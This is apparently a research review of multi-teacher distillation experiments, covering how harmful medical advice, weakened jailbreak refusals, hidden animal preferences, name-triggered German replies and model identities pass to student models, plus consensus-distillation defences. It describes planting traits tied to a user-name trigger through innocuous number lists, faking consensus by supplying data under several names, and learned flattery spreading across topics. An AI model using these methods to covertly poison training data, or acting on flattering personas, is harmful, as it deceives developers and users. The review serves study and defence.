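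It is unclear whether this is less than proportional, because Narang and colleagues do not report how often a model trained on one harmful part alone gives harmful answers. That rate may well be low, since each part had only 1,762 examples and about 30 per cent of the data taught the model to end its responses with a joke rather than to give medical advice. If the rate were about 10 per cent, the pooled result would be almost exactly proportional. The rates near 50 per cent from the first experiment cannot be used instead, because those models were trained on far more medical data and with different settings. The averaged-weights model gave 43 harmful answers here, more than the pooled student, whereas in the first experiment it never gave more.

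### Visible prefixes and hidden animals

The clearest evidence of how a student trained on pooled data handles incompatible habits comes from an experiment by Narang and colleagues, who used the deliberately silly habit of ending answers with a joke. They built four datasets of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions. Every answer opened with its dataset's label, "Eagle:", "Topaz:", "Birch:" or "Cobalt:". The Eagle, Topaz and Birch answers also ended with a joke, but the researchers deleted the jokes from the Cobalt answers.

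The pooled student opened every response with one of the labels and kept many of the jokes. The mixture account predicts this, since every source uses a label, an opening line has room for only one, and it is hard to see how four labels could be averaged. The experiment is also nearly the test of linked habits from the previous section. If the student learned four separate sources, it should omit jokes after "Cobalt:" and include them after the other labels. If it learned labels and jokes as separate traits, about three quarters of its responses should end with a joke whatever the label. The published score cannot distinguish these possibilities because it counts any label as a fault without recording which one was used, but an analysis of the saved responses could.

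Narang and colleagues also pooled sources with hidden preferences. Copies of Qwen3-8B that had been instructed to prefer pandas or eagles generated number sequences, and the researchers combined these with examples that taught the joke ending. Before this training, the model named the panda as its favourite in 4.6 per cent of responses and the eagle in 19.8 per cent. The paper shows the pooled student's result only as a point on a chart, so it can't be compared precisely with the results of the single-source models. The mixture formula would give no direct prediction for this case, because none of the training answers names an animal.

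The evidence is better on how dilution affects a single hidden preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for a particular animal and replaced varying fractions of them with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased teacher. The student's preference for the animal grew with the share of biased lists, but only once that share was large enough. A teacher that supplies a small share of a pool might therefore pass on no hidden traits. But the other lists in this experiment were neutral, and lists from a teacher with a rival preference might have a different effect.

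### Training a student on what the sources agree on

As the pooling lemma in the previous section implies, neither way of averaging lets one source veto a change that another source introduced. Narang and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that does, and they call it Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the starting model on each source's dataset.
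2. Run all the copies together on every prompt from the datasets. At each token, combine their probabilities with a consensus rule, sample the next token from the result, and continue until the response is complete.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the new responses.

The fresh copy matters because it has none of the weight changes from the first stage. The developer needs to know which source each example came from, but not which source is at fault.

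Let p_i(v) be copy i's probability for the next token v, given the prompt and the text so far, and let p_0(v) be the starting model's. The *minimum rule* gives each token the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it and then rescales:

p_min(v) ∝ min_i p_i(v)

The *base-relative rule* uses each copy's changes from the starting model. If every copy made a token more likely, the token's score rises by the smallest increase, and if every copy made it less likely, the score falls by the smallest decrease. If the copies disagree, the token keeps its original score p_0(v). The scores are again rescaled to sum to one.

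The *quorum rule* relaxes the requirement that all copies agree. It scores each token by its q-th highest probability among the copies, so a token scores high only if at least q copies give it a high probability. With four copies, q = 3 uses the third-highest probability, and q = 4 is the same as the minimum rule.

When teachers disagree about refusals, the two unanimous rules would have different effects: the minimum rule would push the student strongly towards a compromise, while the base-relative rule would keep it close to the starting model. The previous section's two teachers refuse 80 and 1 per cent of the time, answer fully 1 and 80 per cent of the time, and both answer partially 19 per cent of the time. If each kind of response is treated as a single token, the minimum rule gives scores of 1 for refusals, 19 for partial answers and 1 for full answers. Partial answers then rise to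 90 per cent, compared with 52 per cent under the geometric mean and 19 per cent in the plain mixture. The base-relative result also depends on the starting model. If that model refuses 40 per cent of the time, answers partially 20 per cent of the time and answers fully 40 per cent of the time, one teacher is above it and the other below it on both refusals and full answers. The rule therefore leaves those two scores unchanged, and the student ends up with almost exactly the starting model's policy.

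In the medical experiment, the base-relative rule worked best. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 80 when the researchers sampled directly from each rule. The pooled students gave 17, 19 and 34 harmful answers.

| Harmful : sound | Minimum | Base-relative | Quorum (3 of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 2:2 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| 3:1 | 13 | 3 | 36 |

Fresh students trained on 4,096 responses from the base-relative rule gave 4, 3 and 2 harmful answers, and their intent accuracy stayed at 86 to 88 per cent. Students kept less of the rule's benefit in the five-to-one experiment, where the rule gave 5 harmful answers in 320 and kept the joke in 251 responses, while the student gave 12 and kept the joke in 203.

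The quorum rule failed when three of the four sources shared the fault. It gave 36 harmful answers, slightly more than plain pooling, because three harmful-advice models meet a quorum of three. The base-relative rule still worked because a single sound source could block the change. Narang and colleagues point out that consensus measures support, not correctness, and that an attacker could fake consensus by supplying data under several names.

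Requiring unanimity also lets any single source block useful behaviour. In the experiment with the four labels, both unanimous rules removed the labels but also removed the jokes, because the "Cobalt" source never told any. With a quorum of three, 104 of 128 responses contained a joke, and a student trained on the quorum's output told jokes in 115. The developer therefore has to set q above the number of sources that share any one fault and no higher than the number that share the benefit, without having measured either number.

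Two further results suggest that the rules would have trouble with teachers whose whole characters differ. In the first, two sources both ended with a humorous remark, but one labelled it "Joke:" and the other "Humor:". The minimum rule treated the labels as unrelated and kept either one in only 5 of 128 responses. Narang and colleagues fixed this by having each copy draft a few short continuations and counting those with similar meanings as support for one another, which raised the number to 111 of 128. Models from different companies phrase nearly everything differently, so combining them would require this matching almost everywhere.

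For the second result, the researchers gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct different favourite animals through their system prompts, without any fine-tuning. When the instruction was strong, the copies shared no likely token at the point of naming the animal, and the minimum rule left no token to choose on about three quarters of the questions. The researchers got answers most of the time only after softening the preference to "a very mild tendency". Self-identification would pose the same problem, since models that reliably name different companies share no answer.

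### Two preferences in one teacher

A single teacher can also have opposed traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied what happens when such a teacher passes on both traits through number sequences. This differs from pooling because each sequence carries traces of both traits, whereas each response in a pool comes from one teacher.

Their experiments with one trait per teacher already show that a student may not acquire its teacher's exact preference. They trained students on data from teachers that loved one of 30 colours, cities or animals, using several models and kinds of data, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became. In 678 of 900 cases, an answer other than the teacher's favourite gained the most. When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 relative to a control student, while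 its log-probability for "vermilion" rose by only 0.16. Early in training, all the reddish colours gained about equally, but red and scarlet later gained more than the others. If preferences on real subjects behave this way, a student could acquire a trait that is only close to its teacher's.

In the two-trait experiment, Zhao and Zhong told the teacher, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to love two colours. They had measured how an instruction to love each colour shifts the model's activations, and used the angle between these shifts to sample 50 "aligned" pairs and 50 "opposed" pairs. Two colours are opposed if their shifts, relative to the average colour, point in partly opposite directions, even if the colours don't look like opposites to a person. Each pair's teacher generated 10,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh student on them. They then compared the probability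 of each colour in this student with its probability in a control student, whose teacher was told to love "two colors" without being told which.

| Outcome, relative to the control | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both colours more likely | 44% | 34% |
| One more likely, one less likely | 22% | 58% |
| Both less likely | 34% | 8% |

In most opposed pairs, one colour ended up above the control and the other below it. The gap between the two colours' gains in log-probability averaged 5.38 for opposed pairs and 3.05 for aligned pairs. This means the ratio of the two colours' probabilities changed by a factor of about 220 in a typical opposed pair and about 21 in a typical aligned pair.

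This result does not look much like a blend, in which both preferences would remain but be weaker. Adding two equally strong vectors should affect both colours equally, so either the vectors differ in strength or one trait displaces the other during training. Prompt order may also contribute, since the first-named colour did better in 67 of the 100 pairs and Zhao and Zhong tested each pair in only one order. They trained each student once, compared all the students with the same control, and present the figures as descriptive. When a colour falls below the control, the other colour is not necessarily the cause, because the experiment has no comparison with a student whose teacher preferred only the first colour.

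A few hand-picked cases include that comparison. When the teacher was instructed to love only red, the student's log-probability for red rose by 8.8 over its control. Adding cerulean to the instruction cut the gain to 5.1, and adding both cerulean and azure turned it into a loss of 1.3. When the researchers added scarlet and crimson instead, the gain stayed at 8.6. But an added preference can weaken the first even when the two are aligned. Among animals, adding only wolf to the instruction for a lion-loving teacher cut the gain for lion from 5.4 to 1.5.

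### One source compared with four

Schaffelder and Gatt are the only researchers in this section who pooled responses from different model families. They compared answers from Llama alone, from four models and from people. Each of the four models answered a random quarter of about 13,500 everyday questions, so nothing in a prompt indicated which model had answered it. They built separate pools from small, medium and large models.

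They then tested how often each student complied with harmful requests wrapped in "jailbreak" text meant to get around refusals. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model scored 4 or 5 on a five-point harmfulness scale.

| Student | Size of teachers | One teacher | Four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Small | 66% | 59% |
| Llama 70B | Small | 64% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | Medium | 22% | 29% |
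| Llama 70B | Large | 30% | 51% |

Before fine-tuning, the figures were 38 per cent for the 8B model and 14 per cent for the 70B model. After training on human answers, they were 54 and 48 per cent. So every kind of fine-tuning weakened the students' refusals. Using several teachers reduced this effect when the teachers were small and increased it when they were medium or large.

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each have well-developed safety behaviour, and that combining their outputs sends "conflicting training signals" which make the student's policy more brittle. There are reasons to doubt this. The training questions were ordinary ones about facts, opinions and creative writing, so the teachers had little reason to refuse and the student saw few if any contradictory refusals. Any conflict would have to be in subtler features of the text. When there was a single teacher,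 it was always a Llama model, so a student trained on Gemini or GPT-4o alone might have lost just as much. And without a harmfulness score for each teacher, we can't tell whether the 51 per cent lies between the teachers' rates or above all of them.

The students' judgments of other models' writing shifted more consistently. Schaffelder and Gatt showed each student pairs of summaries and measured its preference for those by the original Llama. For the 8B student, this preference was 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after fine-tuning on one teacher, 0.159 on four, and close to zero on human answers. Four teachers reduced the preference more than one did in all four comparisons, though the differences were often small. When the 8B students rated summaries one at a time, for example, the preference was 0.105 after one teacher and 0.104 after four.

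Schaffelder and Gatt also measured the perplexity of each teacher's training answers under the original 8B Llama. The median was 1.32 for Llama's own answers, 2.20 for Falcon's, 2.52 for Qwen's and 3.15 for Gemma's. These figures allow a rough check, which the study does not make, of whether the four-teacher student copied the mixture of styles. A student that picked a teacher at random for each response should write text with an average perplexity of about 2.3. The actual student averaged 1.38, barely above the 1.30 of the untrained model, although three quarters of its data came from the other three families.

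Some of this gap is probably an artefact, since the researchers removed outliers before averaging and text that a model samples tends to be more predictable than the text it learned from. The human-data control shows a similar gap, with a perplexity of 2.68 after training on answers with a median of 7.04. The most likely explanation is light training, since the researchers used low-rank adaptation for three passes over the data. After such training, a student may still write more like its starting model than like any of the teachers that supplied most of its data.

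## Experiments in which the prompt reveals the source

In most pools, the prompt contains clues to which teacher answered it, because developers give different teachers different subjects, languages or system prompts. According to the mixture formula, these source cues should give the student a persona that varies with context. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a model trained on unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt could lead the model to continue in the style of Reddit.

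No published experiment with several independent teachers tests prompts that reveal the source. The closest evidence is from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which used one model under different instructions and, in one case, a book.

### German replies for one user name

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They also had it continue sequences without that instruction for users with other names or no name. Every reply was a bare list of numbers, so the training data contained no German. The student was a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, so it started from the same weights as the teacher, as subliminal learning requires. After training the student, the researchers asked it ordinary questions such as "Tell me a short story", with and without a name.

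A student trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, which reduced Michael's share to less than 5 per cent of the data, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training does not explain the change, since repeating the same 5,000 lists for as many steps still produced no German replies. Training on 100,000 of Michael's lists with no ordinary ones produced German replies at most 4 per cent of the time. The effect depended on the name, as German replies disappeared in all nine settings when the researchers deleted the names from every example.

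With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero when all the lists came from either source. It peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were Michael's. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7 per cent with that mixture and peaked at 46 per cent when 35 per cent of the lists were Michael's, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. The effect also required a minimum number of Michael's lists. Among 100,000 ordinary lists, 500 of Michael's produced 18 per cent German replies and 400 produced none.

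One student can learn several such links. Clarke and colleagues combined 30,000 ordinary lists with 3,000 from each of five teachers, which were told to answer in German, French, Spanish, Swahili and Russian respectively. Each teacher had its own user name. When the names suited the languages (Wilhelm, Pierre, Carlos, Juma and Dmitri), the student answered each name only in the matching language in all three runs, although its Swahili was repetitive. When the names were Kevin, Brian, Nancy, Gary and Susan, it learned only German and French. A cue probably works better if the student already associates it with the trait.

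### A nineteenth-century persona for one user name

A language is a much simpler trait than a persona. The trait in Clarke and colleagues' second harmless case is closer to a persona. This case involves no teacher model, so subliminal learning cannot explain it. It builds on the experiment with archaic bird names that Marks and colleagues cite as evidence for persona selection.

The researchers wrote 600 requests for a bird name, each beginning with "Michael:", and answered them with names from Audubon's *Birds of America* that are no longer in use, such as "Arctic Yager". After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave nineteenth-century answers to 8.1 per cent of Michael's general questions, such as how many states the US has. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, so the old names made up only 3 per cent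 of the dataset. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent, while the average for questions under other people's names stayed at about 6 per cent or below.

These rates probably overstate how complete the persona was. A language model scored the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient. A rater checked 220 answers from related runs with another model, all of which the scorer had counted as nineteenth-century, and found a coherent persona in 55.5 per cent. Much of the rest contained archaic fragments. A stricter rater accepted fewer. The fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the evidence for the link to the name is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

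The added data had to resemble the original task to have an effect. In sets of 5,000 examples with 200 old names, the Qwen student showed the persona about 60 per cent of the time when the contrasting answers were modern names for the same birds, and about 40 per cent when they were names of other birds. General instruction data had no effect. In the German experiment, it also had no effect when it replaced all the ordinary lists, but some German replies remained when it replaced only half of them. Clarke and colleagues found that contrasting data can also strengthen harmful traits.

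### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression that divides the credit for a trait between two features of the prompt. In Michael's lists, the German-speaking teacher's influence could belong to the task (continuing numbers) or to the name, because the two always occur together. Let b_task and b_name be the credit each receives, with the full trait equal to 1. For n_p lists with the name and n_c ordinary lists of the same kind, the regression minimises

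n_p · (1 − b_task − b_name)² + n_c · b_task² + a · b_task² + c · b_name²

The first term is small when the two credits add up to the full trait. The second penalises credit to the task, since ordinary lists involve the same task without the trait. The last two keep the student close to its starting model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than a single name and the network can attach a trait to it with a smaller change. Their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, give these results:

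| Training data | Credit to the task | Credit to the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists for Michael | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| The same, plus 5,000 ordinary lists | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus 100,000 ordinary lists | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus 100,000 unrelated examples | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A later conversation may contain the name Michael but not the number task, so only the last column affects the reply. In the first row, the student has credited German to number lists, where it cannot show. The ordinary lists rule out that reading and move the credit to the name. In general,

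b_name = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)]

where q measures how closely the added data match the original task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same prompts without the name). Even with unlimited contrast, b_name cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c/n_p). For 500 lists that limit is 0.25, which would explain why a source needs a minimum number of examples.

Measurements inside two students fit this account. At one late layer, Clarke and colleagues compared each student's activations with the shift that an instruction to speak German causes in the original model. In a student trained only on 100,000 of Michael's lists, the activations had shifted about 14 per cent as far in that direction when the prompt mentioned Michael, and 7 per cent as far when it mentioned another name. In the student trained on the mixture, they had shifted about 80 per cent as far for Michael, and the shift for other names was nearly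 at right angles to the German direction.

Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and it does not account for all the results. It predicts a peak at equal shares when q is 1, but the observed peaks were at 30 and 35 per cent. Matching them would take a q of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is hard to justify for prompts that differ in little except the name. The regression also implies that no number of Michael's lists could teach the link without contrast, yet 50,000 were enough for Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model. Nor does it explain why the number experiment failed with a simpler optimiser. The effect also appeared with full fine-tuning, which counts against the view that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation, but the German replies later disappeared in six of nine full fine-tuning runs.

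### Labels that developers add on purpose

Some developers deliberately label training data by source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a document's web address before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary pre-training with 33 per cent less data. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the label works mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) gives much the same account of unlabelled prompts as Castillo and colleagues. Both studies concern pre-training, and neither measures personas.

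In fine-tuning, researchers have mostly used labels to confine an unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried this with six pairs of traits. In one pair, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was writing in capitals. Most training answers showed both traits and came with a system prompt that asked for capitals. A small clean set, in French without capitals, came with various other prompts. This set was 5 per cent of the distinct examples, repeated until it made up 25 per cent of the training. Across the six pairs, the method greatly reduced the unwanted trait under other prompts and preserved most of the wanted one.

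The researchers then replaced up to half of the answers under the label with clean ones. The unwanted trait under that label fell roughly in line with the share of answers that still showed it. Dilution therefore works if the new answers carry the same cue, which agrees with the mixture formula.

Labels are less reliable when every example carries the same one. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) put the same irrelevant sentence before every training prompt. In some cases, traits such as answering in French or playfully weakened or vanished when the sentence was absent. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more. Each result comes from a single training run.

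O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found that an invented label did not confine an unwanted trait to prompts with the label when the model did not already know what the label meant. When they first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining the label, the trait's rate without the label fell from 49 to 21 per cent on the kind of question used in training. Prompts that resembled the training prompts still brought the trait back, and the benefit did not extend reliably to smaller and larger models.

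Some of this variation may depend on how far a label moves the model from its usual character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins. They measured how far each prompt shifted the model's activations from their default state before training. The larger the shift, the more closely the behaviour stayed tied to its prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Goblin mentions learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Zhao and colleagues chose this behaviour because OpenAI had reported that creature metaphors rewarded under a "nerdy" persona spread to other personas. If the same holds for several teachers, a cue that leaves the student in its usual assistant character will separate the teachers poorly.

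### When each teacher has its own topic

Suppose teacher A wrote the code examples, which make up 5 per cent of the training pool, and teacher B wrote the conversations. The topic of a prompt then indicates which teacher wrote the response. Clarke and colleagues raised this possibility for students of several specialised models but did not test it, so what follows is inference.

The mixture formula implies that adding more of B's conversation should not dilute A's persona on code prompts. Whether B's data would strengthen A's persona, as ordinary lists strengthened German, is less certain. Conversation may be too different from code to provide contrast, just as general instruction data had no effect in the number and bird experiments. B's data might still keep A's habits from spreading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that adding benign data, even of a different kind and format,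 can leave a trait tied to cues from its original training context.

A topic is a poor boundary if the pool contains no contrasting examples at all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models to show one persona on one topic. The persona's rates on the training topic and on a new one approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

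where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, and α and β depend on the pair of topics. For excessive flattery the line was close to equality. A model that learned to flatter users when giving legal advice did so almost as often when giving financial or sports advice. Unsafe advice spread less fully.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the student trained on Michael's lists alone learned no German, but the regression may explain both results. Without contrast, the trait attaches to the task. The trait carries over between legal and sports questions because both ask for advice, whereas a number list has little in common with a chat. By the same reasoning, A's persona should spread from code to similar prompts that B's data don't cover. Casual questions about programming are the hardest to predict because they contain cues to both teachers.

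Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify the generating model before mixing the data, though they have not tested this. A developer cannot remove the topic from a prompt, but can have several teachers answer prompts on every topic. If the dilution result of Dymkiewicz and colleagues extends to whole personas, each teacher's influence on a topic would roughly follow its share of the answers on that topic.

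## Experiments on which parts of a teacher's identity and style pass on

Most experiments so far followed one trait at a time. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 measured several parts of a persona in the same student and found that they did not all change together. In the first, a student often gave its teacher's name but kept its own political positions. In the second, students' writing became more like one model's while they still gave another model's name. Neither experiment pooled several teachers, so they offer only indirect evidence about students trained on a pool.

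### A name learned from answers that contain no names

In July 2026 a researcher tested whether students would pick up a teacher's name from answers that never mention it. The training data were seven sets of answers to 1,000 everyday requests, one written by people and one by each of six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. The researcher removed any example that mentioned a model, a laboratory or AI, and fine-tuned each student on one set. Each student then answered each of 22 questions about its identity eight times, with no system prompt. Another model recorded which name the student gave.

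The clearest results came from the base version of the open model OLMo-3-32B, which has had pre-training but no post-training. The control trained on human data named Claude in 2.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.8 per cent for the student trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 54.0 per cent for the student trained on Claude Sonnet 5's. When asked "who do you work for lol", the student of Claude Sonnet 4 named Anthropic seven times out of eight, and the student of GPT-4o named OpenAI equally often.

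Before training, the student identified as GPT in 25.6 per cent of answers. Training on human answers raised this to 45.5 per cent, and training on GPT-4o's answers instead raised it to 70.5 per cent, so only the last 25 points can come from GPT-4o's text. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on this student.

The researcher's explanation starts with pre-training. Web text now contains a lot of chatbot output, often close to the chatbot's name. A network that has read enough of it learns what Claude's prose looks like and also that the speaker of such prose calls itself Claude, which is roughly what the persona selection model would lead one to expect. Several observations fit this:

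- OLMo-3's pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times.
- Across nine base models, the effect grew with the date of the pre-training data. GPT-4o's answers raised GPT claims in all of them except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Gemini's answers raised Gemini claims only in two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5.
- Students mostly named an older, better-known member of the teacher's family and not the teacher itself.

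The last observation is hard to explain if the answers encode exactly which model wrote them. The effect also differs from subliminal learning as Cloud and colleagues described it, because the teachers and students came from unrelated model families.

Post-training weakened the effect, though unevenly. Among ten students that had already been through post-training, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B changed their names most readily. OpenAI's GPT-OSS only became more likely to call itself GPT. NVIDIA's Nemotron models hardly changed, possibly because NVIDIA includes identity examples in its recent training data.

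These figures come from one training run per student and dataset and only 22 questions, so small differences between teachers mean little. The jump from 2.8 to 52.8 per cent is too large for these limits to matter.

### Whether the name follows the style or the writer

To find out what in Claude Sonnet 4's answers passed on the name, the researcher had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite them in broken "caveman" English without formatting. Three instruction-tuned students that had responded strongly to the originals then trained on the rewritten versions. The effect nearly disappeared in two of them, while the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 percentage points. The researcher concluded that the name passes on mainly through style. However, GPT-4.1-mini wrote every sentence of the new data, so the effect would also have shrunk if the students had been reacting to some subtler trace of Claude's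 authorship.

A follow-up by other researchers in August 2026 separated style from authorship. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers while imitating one another, with Gemini answering in the style of Claude, for example. The prompt either named the model to imitate or gave the teacher three anonymous examples of that model's answers to continue in the same way. The study fine-tuned three students (the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B) on each of the six pairings in both versions. Each of the 36 fine-tunes used 1,000 answers with identity references removed.

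The researchers measured writing style with a classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers had written an ordinary answer. It was correct 82.1 per cent of the time. They compared each student with one trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers.

| Measure | Average change towards the imitated model |
|---|---|
| Teachers' answers | +13.71 points |
| Students' writing on new prompts | +10.64 points |
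| Students' claims about who they are | +0.28 points (95% interval −1.62 to 2.18) |

Students still claimed to be the model that had actually written their data at a rate 17.7 points above the control trained on human data. Students whose writing moved furthest towards the imitated model's style were no more likely to identify themselves as that model.

The separation between name and style is less clear than it looks from the averages. The imitations were partial, and in 35 of 36 cases the classifier still attributed more of the student's writing to the true author than to any other model. Fully replacing one teacher's answers with another's would shift the classifier's attributions by roughly 70 points, and the imitations produced about a fifth of that shift. Ordinary training on a teacher's answers raised the student's claims to be that teacher by 17.1 points on average. If these claims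 rose in proportion to the shift in style, the imitations would have raised them by about three points, which the interval only narrowly excludes.

The most successful imitation is better evidence. When Gemini copied GPT-4o from examples, the students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT, averaged over three training seeds, while their claims to be GPT changed by −2.46 points (interval −6.34 to 1.41). GPT is an awkward target, though, because the Qwen student called itself GPT 25 points less often even after training on GPT-4o's ordinary answers. The researchers have no explanation for this. Most of the other results come from a single training seed.

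Comparison with the human-data control can overstate how much of a teacher's identity passes on. Training on human answers strongly suppressed the names that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek had given before, and training on model-written answers suppressed them less. If GPT-OSS calls itself GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than after training on human answers, some of the difference may come from a name it already used rather than one it learned from GPT-4o.

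If the name does follow the writer, something in the text must identify the writer even through an imitation. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) shows that such traces are hard to remove. A simple classifier picked the right author among eight models 81.4 per cent of the time. After another model fully paraphrased every response and the researchers removed formatting, punctuation and capitals, the classifier was still right 55.9 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. It is therefore plausible that a trace survives imitation, but nobody has shown that it affects which name a student model gives itself.

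DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved differently from the other two students. When the teacher, Gemini, imitated Claude, DeepSeek's identity claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points if Gemini's instruction named Claude, and by 15.9 points if Gemini saw only examples. Its writing, however, shifted more after the examples (15.57 points) than after the named instruction (10.96). DeepSeek was also the student that kept part of its Claude identity after the caveman rewriting. It may be responding to what Claude tends to include or advise, which Gemini can copy and which remains when the wording changes.

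Larger datasets may also weaken the rule that a teacher's name does not pass to the student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave a Qwen teacher a false identity through its system prompt. The teacher then generated material unrelated to identity, with all model names excluded, to train a student from Google's Gemma family. The student needed 100,000 examples to rank the false identity first among the candidates when that identity was GPT or Claude, and 50,000 when it was Llama or Mistral. The control students learned from the same Qwen teacher without the false identity, so Qwen's ordinary text cannot account for the result.

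That seems to contradict the imitation experiment, where training on Gemini's imitation of Claude left most students no more inclined to say "Claude". The most obvious difference is the amount of data, since the imitation experiment used 1,000 answers, a hundredth of what a Claude or GPT identity needed. The measurements also differ, and ranking candidate names can detect a preference that seldom shows when a student answers freely. For now, the claim that names follow the writer holds for small fine-tunes and should not be extended to a developer's full dataset.

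### A new name with the old opinions

The July experiment also tested whether a student that takes on its teacher's name takes on its opinions too. The student was the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It called itself Claude in 0.6 per cent of answers before the experiment's training, 4.0 per cent after training on human answers, and 40.3 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. The researcher then asked the student 20 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics, five times each, and sorted the answers into four groups: asserting the Chinese government's position, refusing, presenting both sides, or criticising the government.

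The student kept Qwen's positions. In all five samples, it described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five of its answers and called the island's status "complex and contested", and GPT-4o also hedged. Both teachers almost never asserted the Chinese government's position on the 20 questions, while every fine-tuned version of Qwen asserted it much more often.

The 1,000 everyday answers presumably never mentioned Taiwan, and Qwen's earlier post-training had probably addressed it directly, so a change in the model's view of Taiwan would have been surprising. The finding also comes from one student and one subject, so we can infer little from it about opinions in general. It does show that a model's name can change without changing an opinion the user might expect to go with it.

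The researcher asked about identity and about China in separate conversations, so the results don't show whether one answer affects the other. The student identified as Claude in only two out of five answers, and it may answer political questions differently right after doing so. Asking for its name and then its opinion in the same conversation would be an easy way to test this.

### Reasoning style without the performance

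Writing style passes from teacher to student more dependably than names or opinions do. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced each word with its part of speech, so that only sentence structure remained. Small students from several model families reproduced the constructions most typical of their own teacher. The trace was also detectable after further training. The researchers tested twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, most of which other groups had since trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods, and identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, used a different method on six students of GPT, Claude or Gemini and attributed 63.3 to 93.6 per cent of each student's texts to the right family. Two of those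 students had learned from GPT but were built on different starting models, and both were identified as students of GPT.

A model's habits of reasoning before it answers pass on as well. *Learning to Learn from Context* gives the median length of the reasoning for three teachers and their students, alongside their scores on CL-bench:

| Teacher | Teacher's reasoning (tokens) | Student's reasoning (tokens) | Teacher's score | Student's score |
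|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 | 2,936 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3,764 | 4,109 | 27.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 7,850 | 7,626 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

Before training, the student reasoned for 3,026 tokens and scored 13.7. Training on any of the three teachers raised its score and brought the length of its reasoning within 10% of that teacher's. The students trained on GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T scored close to their teachers. Kimi-K3 solves more of the tasks than Qwen3.8-2.4T with about half as much reasoning, but the student trained on it scored well below it.

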